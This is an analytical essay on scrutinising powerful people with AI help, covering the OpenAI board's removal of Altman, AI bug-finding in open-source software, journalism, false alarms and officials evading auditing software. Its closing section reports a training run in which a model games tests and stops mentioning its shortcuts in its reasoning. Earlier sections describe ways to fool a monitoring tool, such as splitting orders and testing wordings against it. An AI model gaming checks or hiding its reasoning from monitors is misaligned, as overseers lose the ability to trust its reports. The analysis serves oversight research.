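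One of the four, Helen Toner, gave examples on a podcast the following May. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey writes that when Altman said a safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

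Much of the other evidence came from colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, using screenshots mostly from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. He didn't show it to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If obedient AI had been doing Murati's job, the board might not have had the screenshots.

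The directors told staff and the public almost nothing about why they had removed Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many had money at stake, since the company had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

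The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. The summary doesn't settle whether Toner's examples were accurate, and outsiders can't check the full review.

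AI could have helped the directors with the early links of the accountability chain. With their own access to launch plans and safety approvals, they wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's account or on Twitter. They could also have had a model read the 30,000 documents before the vote instead of leaving that to lawyers afterwards. They would have needed this access in advance, because a formal request for that many records would have warned Altman.

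The dismissal failed later, when the people whose cooperation the board needed didn't believe it had good reasons. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anybody stay and work for his replacement. A short, documented account of what Altman had told the directors and what the records showed might have won over some employees. It might still not have been enough, because so much of their money depended on the company's future and Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

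## Spreading the search among journalists and volunteers

OpenAI's directors relied heavily on what a few colleagues had noticed about Altman. Open-source developers invite far more people to look for mistakes by publishing their code so that anyone can read it and report what they find.

The programmer Eric Raymond set out the theory behind this in the 1990s, in *Release Early, Release Often*, part of an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. His summary was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's law after Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds. He thought it worked because people look at a program in different ways, so a bug that baffles most of them will be obvious to someone. He also expected volunteers to be good at finding bugs, because only people who cared about a program would learn how it worked and try to fix it.

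The law makes four claims: people can read the code, they do read it, they are competent enough to spot the flaws, and somebody then fixes them. Publishing the code guarantees only the first. Political scrutiny depends on much the same claims about contracts and emails.

### Heartbleed and xz

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. The flaw could expose passwords and other private data. OpenSSL released the faulty version in March 2012, and nobody reported the flaw until April 2014, when a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently. Anyone could have read the code in those two years, but OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Many companies that depended on it seem to have assumed that somebody else was checking the code.

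The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in 1999 that publishing code doesn't mean anyone will examine it. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, he later cited research by the code-sharing site GitHub that found vulnerabilities went undetected for four years on average.

In 2024 one engineer caught a much more deliberate problem, a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the tool. Its only maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, came to trust Jia Tan and shared control of the project, and Jia Tan then hid the backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by chance when he investigated why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux users had not yet received it.

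Open code helped Freund trace the delay, which supports Raymond's view. But the outcome depended on one unusually curious person, and everyone else who could have read the code had missed the backdoor.

More people working on a program can also make it worse. Meneely and Williams (2009) studied one version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. The number of developers may not be the cause, since complicated files need more changes and are more likely to contain bugs. These developers were also writing code, whereas Raymond's argument is mostly about people checking it. Still, an investigation could reasonably let hundreds of people search the records and only a few write up the findings.

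### What AI found, and who fixed it

AI has done much to solve the problem of unread code. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found most of the flaws that the organisers had planted, along with 18 real ones (Galea Curmi and Wilde, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

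The results were even better for the web browser Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. A newer Claude model had found 271 of those, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. One bug that AI found was 20 years old. Mozilla's software makes the model build and run a test for each suspected bug, which filters out most speculative reports. More than 100 people then contributed code to the effort, and many worked long days.

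Most open-source projects have nothing like Mozilla's staff. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The May figures come from a copy that Openwall (2026) posted, and the November ones from Anthropic (2026):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
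| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. These figures make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many reports were recent and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. The firms confirmed 94% of those, so the unreviewed candidates probably include thousands more real flaws.

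VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It counts only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and about 1,650 duplicates. It takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the bugs first while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. If so, the duplicates mostly show that Claude found the same bugs repeatedly.

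However, a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so flaws no longer stay private for long, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). So from January 2027, Anthropic will generally wait only 30 days before publishing a serious flaw and 45 days before publishing others, instead of 90.

Torvalds told Raymond that finding a problem was harder than understanding it. AI has reversed this for curl, a free data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, used to complain mainly about worthless AI reports, but now he gets too many good ones. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says it takes hours or days to judge whether a report describes a real vulnerability, while the fix is usually quick. He quotes a security company's estimate that an AI scan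 of one large business program cost $315, while paying engineers to review the scan's 3,560 findings would have cost $128,000.

On 5 November 2026 curl received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability the report described. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still waiting two weeks later.

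AI can write patches too, but somebody has to check them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study which found that half of the AI-written security patches it examined don't work. It seems more helpful to do some of the checking before anything reaches the maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

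### AI in two newspaper-style investigations

Journalists have used AI in a similar way, to decide which parts of a huge collection to read first.

For *Missing in Chicago* (2023), Trina Reynolds-Tyler of the Invisible Institute and Sarah Conway of City Bureau, two nonprofit newsrooms, investigated how the city's police handled missing-person cases. They had thousands of police misconduct files from 2011 to 2015, which the city had released under a court order. About 200 Chicago volunteers helped label complaints by subject to train a machine-learning tool called Judy. Judy searched the written accounts in the files and found 54 allegations of misconduct connected to missing people.

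The software couldn't verify the complaints. The reporters interviewed families and compared their accounts with police records. The police had classified 99.8% of missing-person cases between 2000 and 2021 as non-criminal, but the reporters identified 11 that were probably homicides. Their series won a Pulitzer Prize.

In 2024 *New York Times* reporters obtained more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of the Election Integrity Network, an activist group led by the lawyer Cleta Mitchell. They used AI to transcribe the recordings and language models to search the text for relevant passages. The reporters read each passage themselves and checked quotations against the recordings. They described how the group had organised activists around the country to challenge voter registrations and pressure election officials.

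Both teams could check what the software found by opening the file or replaying the tape, which gave them some of the confirmation that Mozilla's automatic tests provide for bugs. It was harder for them to know what the software had missed. If Judy missed a complaint, the reporters had no easy way to find out, and Judy would probably have missed it again on a second run.

### Ten searchers with the same blind spots

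Suppose ten volunteers each search a city's contracts, and each has a 20% chance of noticing a particular rigged one. If they succeed or fail independently, all ten miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one finds it about 89% of the time. If they all rely on the same AI model, and it misses the same contracts for all of them, the group's chance of finding it is still 20%, the same as one volunteer's.

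Between these extremes, the number of different models matters much more than the number of volunteers:

| Models that the ten volunteers use | Chance that anyone finds the contract |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

The table's assumption that different models fail independently is too optimistic, because some wrongdoing is hard for every model to detect. Suppose each volunteer has a 40% chance of finding any given contract in one half of the rigged contracts, and no chance of finding those in the other half. Each volunteer still finds 20% on average. But ten volunteers with ten different models will find only about 50% between them, and recruiting another hundred would hardly help.

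AI bug-finding shows both effects. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small or cheap models the files containing 95 known vulnerabilities and let each model search four times. Each model found between 38 and 65. Together they found 84, but all ten missed the other 11. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all ten missing a given flaw would have been about 0.03%, and they would probably have found all 95.

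The true overlap may be even greater. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-finding, and its own AI originally found all 95 flaws, so the test left out any flaw that AI can't find.

Using several models still helped. One search by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by the best model alone. Twelve searches split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws and cost $66, while the best model's four searches cost $128. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of a different program, no setup found more than about 60% of the 265 confirmed flaws, and 14% of them were found by only one model.

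Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that companies train their models on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models. It cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more similar errors. So a newsroom that buys the three best models may get less variety than it expects, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

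### Choosing the people, the tools and the repairers

When recruiting volunteers, different knowledge can be worth more than greater skill. If nine volunteers share a model that finds 20% of rigged contracts, a tenth with the same model adds nothing. A retired road engineer who reads the contracts herself and finds only 10% would raise the group's chance of catching a given rigged contract to 28%, if her blind spots are unrelated to the model's. She may notice, for example, that a contract lists more asphalt than a road of that length needs.

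People who volunteer to investigate a government often oppose it, so they may search the mayor's contracts thoroughly and skip those that their own party signed. Recruiting volunteers from several parties would get more of the records checked and make the findings easier to believe.

The planted-error test that a legislative committee can use on one tool can also help a group choose among several, if the group records which errors each tool catches. Suppose that out of 20 errors, tool A finds 12, B finds 11 and C finds 8. If A and B together find 13, but A and C together find 17, the group should use A and C. It would have to repeat the test after updates, which can change which errors a model misses.

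Too much overlap between searchers is also wasteful. Raymond thought duplicated work was rarely a problem for Linux, but Stenberg now gets duplicate reports because so many people run the same tools. Volunteers can keep a shared list of findings, provided each finishes searching before reading it. Otherwise they will all start looking for whatever the first person found.

Somebody also has to deal with what the group finds. In October 2026 curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they started handling all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will help to assess and fix the flaws, although attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports. Brazil's expense-checking volunteers sent 587 requests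 to one small office without such an agreement.

Maintainers want their software to work, but a minister who rigged a contract does not want to correct it. Even in software, the person who planted the flaw in xz shared control of the project. Political findings should therefore go to someone who is independent of the people they concern and has time to read them, such as an auditor or a court.

Reporters need time to check the leads that AI models find. Two reporters who each check five leads a week would need 50 weeks to check 500. A third reporter would cut that to about 33 weeks, while another AI model would probably make the list longer.

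## Handling false alarms and hostile investigations

Suppose an auditor has a log of a million instructions that officials gave their AI systems, and 100 of them were improper. Her software catches 95% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take her about 1,680 hours, or about 42 weeks of full-time work.

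Even if the software caught all 100 improper instructions, its precision would still be only about 1%. Cutting the share of proper instructions it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise its precision to nearly 9%.

She could also search a smaller part of the log where wrongdoing is more likely. If half of the improper instructions were among 10,000 that senior officials gave in the month before an election, the same software would produce about 48 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 32%. But she would miss the 50 improper instructions outside that part of the log.

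### Checking each alarm again

A reviewer, either a person or a different model, could also check every alarm before it reaches her. If the reviewer keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises to about 46%, and she can get through them in four days, but she misses 14 or 15 improper instructions instead of five.

This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. But some innocent instructions look bad to almost any reader. A government lawyer who asks whether it would be legal to dismiss all the election staff may look like someone planning to do it. Suppose that some share of the software's false alarms always fool the reviewer too, and the reviewer still rejects 99% of the others:

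| Share of false alarms that always fool the reviewer | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 46% |
| 1% | 199 | 30% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,049 | 2% |

Even a small overlap in mistakes makes the review much less useful. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, it would help to give the reviewer different evidence, such as personnel records showing whether anyone dismissed the election staff.

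### How often models guess

One cause of false alarms is that AI models often give an answer when they should admit they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

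OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. New versions don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose again with GPT-6.2.

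The share of all responses that are wrong is much lower. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, so fewer than 5% of its responses were wrong. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that about 17% of its responses were wrong.

The auditor can't replace the 1% in her calculation with any of these figures, because the test measures recall of facts and her software reads the log directly. The figures are still a reason for her to prefer a model that guesses less, since many instructions in a log are ambiguous and she can't test what a minister meant the way Mozilla could test whether a suspected bug was real.

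Companies' own figures may not help much either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. Artificial Analysis measures hallucination differently, so its figure of 51% and OpenAI's 2% could both be right for the same model.

She would do better to test the software on a few hundred instructions that people have already judged. She could also reword her question, or ask whether an instruction was proper rather than whether it was improper, and check that the answers are consistent. Artificial Analysis includes a consistency test like this in its index of how well models make decisions.

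### Overload without malice

The curl project started paying people who reported security flaws in April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Seven reports had recently arrived within 16 hours, and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. Each report can take hours to judge. The project concluded that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

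Stenberg had already tried gentler measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

Rejecting every report written with AI would have been a mistake. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Most of the reports that Anthropic sent curl in November 2026 also described real problems.

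Journalists now get similar messages from people who mean no harm. *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Russian man who had lost his Instagram account and 13 years of photos. ChatGPT suggested that he contact journalists, gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email. Someone else asked eight news outlets for an "independent investigation" into why their phone had no signal. A third message was a complaint about an unreliable ChatGPT assistant called Captain NORBERTA. The assistant had written the complaint itself and attached a "verified evidence appendix".

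Koebler's newsroom has received dozens of these AI-written tips in a few months. Some may be of public concern, so he can't delete them all. A tip about a rigged contract could arrive in the same polished style, with the same kind of appendix.

Public bodies face this problem on a larger scale. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or length of requests. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of the cases, the main cause was that people could easily produce legally sophisticated text, which they then submitted by hand.

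Freedom of information offices are among those affected. Scotland's information commissioner told the civic technology charity mySociety that his office was seeing unprecedented levels of requests (mySociety, *New ICO guidance*, 2026). Markson (2026) reports in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* that requests to British government departments and agencies have reached record highs. Some of these requests cite rulings that don't exist.

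It's hard to know how much of this AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues note that some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release and that their method can't establish cause. Officials blamed AI in 69% of the study's cases, and officials who want fewer requests have a reason to blame it. The strain has so far been moderate compared with earlier mass campaigns.

### Deliberate abuse

Some people use easily made accusations to attack others. Schmitz and colleagues found a few organised campaigns among their cases, including mass challenges to American voter registrations. Such challenges produce many false alarms for the same reason as the auditor's log. If 2,000 of a state's five million registered voters are ineligible, software as accurate as the auditor's would challenge 1,900 of them and almost 50,000 eligible voters. A campaign that wants to keep people from voting may not mind these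 errors, particularly if the people it challenges have to prove they are eligible.

Mass requests for records are harder to judge. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Metric Media, a right-wing network of more than a thousand sites filled with auto-generated articles, has filed thousands of requests on subjects such as voter rolls, school curricula and transgender inmates. Voter rolls and curricula are legitimate subjects for reporting, but a campaign could also use such requests to harass an election clerk, for example by asking for all her emails every week and publishing the most embarrassing sentence.

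A minister could use false alarms against his own staff. If an employee sends ten instructions a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, she will have about 25 false alarms in a working year. A minister who wants to get rid of her can cite the worst-looking one and ignore similar alarms about his friends. Overseers should therefore be suspicious if a disciplinary case rests on an alarm that nobody would have followed up for another employee.

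True accusations can also mislead. Suppose two parties have each signed ten rigged contracts, but a newspaper searches only one party's. Every story it publishes may be accurate, but its readers will think that only one party is corrupt. If the newspaper published a list of the contracts it searched, readers could at least see what it left out.

Fabricated evidence is a more direct danger, and AI can produce it even when nobody intends to deceive. *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal* (Cole, 2026) describes a lawyer who submitted false testimony and nonexistent witnesses to a court after using ChatGPT. A judge can check a claim about testimony against the trial record, but a forged chat between a minister and an AI would be harder to catch because anyone can type a convincing one. Before publishing a chat from a stranger, a reporter should try to get the original,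 with its date and account name, from the agency or the AI company.

Principals can also flood overseers with material to hide something.

### Calling proper requests vexatious

An official who wants to avoid scrutiny can treat an honest request as part of this abuse. The ICO tells British authorities they must answer a valid request even if AI wrote it and got some facts wrong. If the request is too broad, they should help the requester narrow it. But they may consider refusing requests as vexatious if, for example, a group uses AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign, or someone keeps pursuing a matter that the authority has said it considers closed.

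Both examples describe nuisances, but they could also describe good scrutiny. If a council approves a waste incinerator, 200 residents may each ask a chatbot how to find out why, and the council will get 200 similar requests. Authorities also benefit from treating embarrassing matters as closed. Chicago's police would have liked to close the matter of the Laquan McDonald footage before the mayor's election.

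British law has no special rules for requests written by AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that, under the ICO's guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how someone produced it. This seems right, although a bad motive is easy to allege and hard to disprove. Officials could avoid the question in the incinerator case by publishing one full answer and sending everybody the link. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* similarly favours replacing many private exchanges with efficient collective ones.

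### Whom each remedy shuts out

Governments tend to reach for whatever they can introduce quickly. Schmitz and colleagues found that they had added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 17% of cases, and AI tools of their own in 25%. Most remedies also exclude some people who have done nothing wrong:

| Remedy | Whom it would stop | Whom else it would shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Verification before publication | Careless accusers | Volunteers with no time or money to verify |
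| Reputation scores | Known time-wasters, until they open new accounts | Newcomers and anonymous whistleblowers |
| Fees | People sending trivial requests | Poor people |
| Rate limits | One person sending hundreds of requests | Busy reporters, and people without the required ID |
| Penalties for bad faith | Forgers and serial harassers | Honest people who can't afford a lawyer |
| Right of reply | Accusers who leave out the other side | Nobody directly, but it warns the accused |

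Fees look like the worst way to limit hostile requests. At $10 a request, a well-funded campaign could send 5,000 requests for $50,000, while a benefit claimant might not be able to afford one. Fees also don't prevent a single request from running to hundreds of pages.

Rate limits are better if they apply separately to each agency. A limit of ten open requests per person at each agency would not have affected Steven Hsieh, who spread his 150 requests over more than 120 local governments. Under the same limit, Brazil's expense-checking volunteers would have needed 59 people to send their 587 requests to one office at the same time. A campaign with enough members could still get around the limit. Enforcing it also requires checking identity in some way, which could expose a whistleblower, so anonymous tips should go through a separate channel.

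Penalties should apply only to provable dishonesty, such as forging a document, and a court should impose them. California's original bill would have let agencies take people to court over requests the agencies considered malicious, which could frighten off someone who has merely made a mistake.

Requiring verification and a right of reply makes more sense for publication than for private complaints. A citizen should be able to send an auditor an unproven suspicion, but a newspaper shouldn't print it. Rosie's Twitter account named politicians over claims that nobody had confirmed, and it would have been fairer if a person had checked each receipt first. Small groups could share a fact-checker so that this rule didn't stop them from publishing. An investigator should secure a copy of the records before asking the accused for a reply, since the warning gives the accused time to delete them.

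### Deciding which alarms to check

An auditor who can't check every alarm can rank them by how much harm she expects to uncover per hour. Suppose one alarm takes an hour to check and has a 50% chance of revealing a duplicate $4,000 payment, so checking it is worth $2,000 an hour. Another takes ten hours and has only a 5% chance of revealing that a road contract was overpriced by $1 million. Checking that one is worth $5,000 an hour, so she should do it first. She shouldn't rank alarms by how urgent the sender says they are, because Stenberg found that people labelled every report critical.

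An order to soldiers or a threat to an election has no sensible dollar value, so alarms about either should go straight to a person.

If the auditor checks only the highest-ranked alarms, officials could learn to keep each theft small enough that nobody checks it, as Brazil's thresholds allowed deputies to do. She would also never learn whether the low-ranked alarms were accurate. Spending perhaps a tenth of her time on randomly chosen alarms would help with both problems and give her an unbiased estimate of the software's precision.

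Random checks are nearly useless for finding improper instructions the software missed. Only five of the 989,906 unflagged instructions in her log are improper, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. She would learn more from the planted-error test that a legislative committee can use on its tools.

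## Detecting deliberate concealment

The auditor's software catches 95% of improper instructions when officials write them without thinking about the auditor. An official who knows how she searches can word his instructions differently or keep them out of the log.

Suppose a welfare minister wants to suspend the benefits of 400 people who marched against the government. An obedient AI will compile the list, so he mainly has to worry about who might find out. He has several ways to hide what he is doing, and institutions can respond to each:

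| What the minister does | What an institution can do |
|---|---|
| Gives the order aloud | Make the payment system reject any suspension that lacks a named official and a reason |
| Uses a chatbot on his own laptop | Reverse any decision based on a list that has no log behind it |
| Splits the order into innocent parts | Let one auditor see the logs of every office, and start from the people who lost benefits |
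| Buries the facts in a huge or complicated file | Set the format, and make a senior official sign a short list of the main facts |
| Writes documents to get past the auditor's software | Change some tests without notice, and have people read a random sample |
| Attacks the auditor's reputation | Give her a fixed term and budget, and let a rival body repeat her work |

### Orders that never reach the log

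Spoken orders used to leave witnesses, as President Yoon's phone calls did. With AI doing the work, the minister may not need to speak to anyone. But his order still has to stop payments, and the payment system is the easiest place to force him to leave a record. If the system requires a reason for each suspension, somebody has to enter 400 false reasons, which an auditor can check against the claimants' files.

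Rules about which logs officials must keep do little to stop a minister from hiding his AI use on a private laptop. If he runs an open-weight model on it, no company has a copy of his prompts either. Reversing decisions that lack a log would at least deny him the result he wanted. Honest officials sometimes lose files, so they should be allowed to make a reversed decision again with a proper record.

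Splitting an order is harder to counter. The minister could ask one system to identify faces in photos of the march "for crowd safety", ask another for a list of claimants in the same districts, and match the two in a spreadsheet. Software that judges one instruction at a time might flag none of this. It could check combinations instead, but there are far too many to consider. A set of 1,000 instructions contains about 166 million possible groups of three, and wrongly flagging even one group in a thousand would raise about 166,000 false alarms.

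Starting with the 400 people and looking for what they have in common takes much less effort. The auditor probably has no record of who marched, and should not have one, so she may need a claimant to notice that their friends from the march have all lost their benefits too.

### Facts buried in long documents

People used to be able to hide a fact in 9,000 pages because nobody had time to read them all. AI can read them all, but it may ignore an important fact when it reaches a conclusion. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, put a specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, into filings by twelve American companies and asked models whether to sell the shares. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the risk raised the main model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. When they lengthened the filings with unrelated text, the risk stopped having any more effect than a neutral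 paragraph somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Yet when asked about the risk directly, the model could still find it in all twelve filings at 128,000 tokens.

The same pattern appeared with real disclosures in twenty complete annual reports. Padding may be less useful against better models, since the largest open-weight model still responded to the risk at 128,000 tokens. Giving the main model more time to reason didn't help. Having it summarise the filing in pieces was worse, because the summaries left out the risk. Extracting the relevant facts and restating them just before the decision did help, raising the effect to 8.5 points at full length.

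This is an early draft about investment decisions, so the numbers may not carry over to a committee reading a benefits rule. But it suggests that the committee's planted-error test should check whether the error changes the tool's verdict on the rule, as well as whether the tool can find the error when asked about it.

Complicated language can also hide bad news. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, studied 55,719 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004. He measured their length and their Fog index, which estimates how many years of education a reader needs:

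Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

For example, a report with 30 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 20, and a score of 18 or more counts as unreadable. Li found that companies with lower earnings filed longer reports that were harder to read, though the difference was small. The stronger result was that among profitable companies, profits were less likely to last at those with harder-to-read reports.

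One innocent explanation for complicated reports of poor results is that bad news takes more explaining. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) found evidence against this. The companies most likely to have manipulated their earnings to beat the previous year's wrote more complicated discussions of their results, even though they were reporting an improvement. But *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) points out that complicated language can also give readers useful technical detail. An auditor could reasonably use a high Fog score, which indicates complicated writing, to decide what to read first, but it would be poor evidence of wrongdoing.

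Obscure writing can also backfire. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp found that investors rely more on outside information when a company's disclosures are hard to read (described in American Accounting Association, 2017). Clear disclosures may make investors rely on the company too much. So the minister might hide the march better with a short, pleasant report that leaves it out, and AI makes such reports very easy to write.

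### Writing for machine readers

Companies have had years to adapt to software that reads their reports. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*. They counted a download as automated if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that had requested more than 50 companies' filings that day. The count is an upper limit on machine reading, since some people download files in bulk and never analyse them.

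They also scored how easily a program could read each filing, including how easily it could separate tables from text and extract the numbers. Filings with expected automated downloads one standard deviation higher scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on this measure. Other downloads made almost no difference. This kind of adaptation helps overseers, who want files that software can read.

The companies also changed their vocabulary. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that signal trouble in financial documents, and investors built the lists into their software. The lists included words about lawsuits, such as "claimant" and "tort", and about uncertainty, such as "contingency". After 2011, companies that expected many machine readers used fewer of the listed negative words than other companies did. Their use of words from an older Harvard list, designed for ordinary English,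 did not fall in the same way. Cao and colleagues also analysed 43,462 recorded conference calls and found that managers sounded more positive when they expected more machines to be listening.

The timing and the comparison between the two lists are fairly convincing evidence that companies were responding to the software. Avoiding the word "claimant" is much less serious than hiding a lawsuit, though, and a modern language model would understand a sentence about a customer who went to court. Companies may still adapt to better software. In the version published in 2023, Cao and colleagues found further evidence of adaptation after 2018, when the language model BERT became available. The effect was stronger in companies that needed to raise money and in those with less reason to fear lawsuits, which suggests that penalties for misleading documents would reduce it.

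More generally, a detection program learns from documents that people wrote before it existed, so its training data contains no examples of how people will respond to it.

If the minister has a copy of the auditor's software, he can also test different wordings of his order before he sends it. Suppose the software catches any given wording 95% of the time. An untested wording has a 5% chance of getting through, but if he tests 100, he has a 99% chance of finding one that the software misses, assuming the results are independent. They won't be entirely independent, but he can test thousands. Officials in Brazil can already do this with Alice.

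It makes sense for the auditor to keep some of her tests secret and change them often. But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether the tests are fair. She could let a second auditor, perhaps one the opposition chose, inspect everything in private and publish the error rates.

### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

AI training gives a clearer example of how a penalty can lead to hidden misconduct. Models sometimes cheat to get a high score, for instance by making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The cheating often appears in the reasoning they write before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

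According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number it failed to mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

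In a similar run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The model may not have intended to hide anything. Training strengthened whatever scored well, and reasoning that mentioned a shortcut scored worse. A minister doesn't go through thousands of graded attempts, but he can see a penalty coming and change his behaviour before anyone catches him. Unlike a model in training, though, people have reasons to keep honest records. A civil servant may want proof that she objected, and Worthy and Hazell found no chilling effect from Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The training run is therefore very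 weak evidence of how many officials will hide things, but better evidence that penalising the mention of an act while still rewarding the act makes the record less useful.

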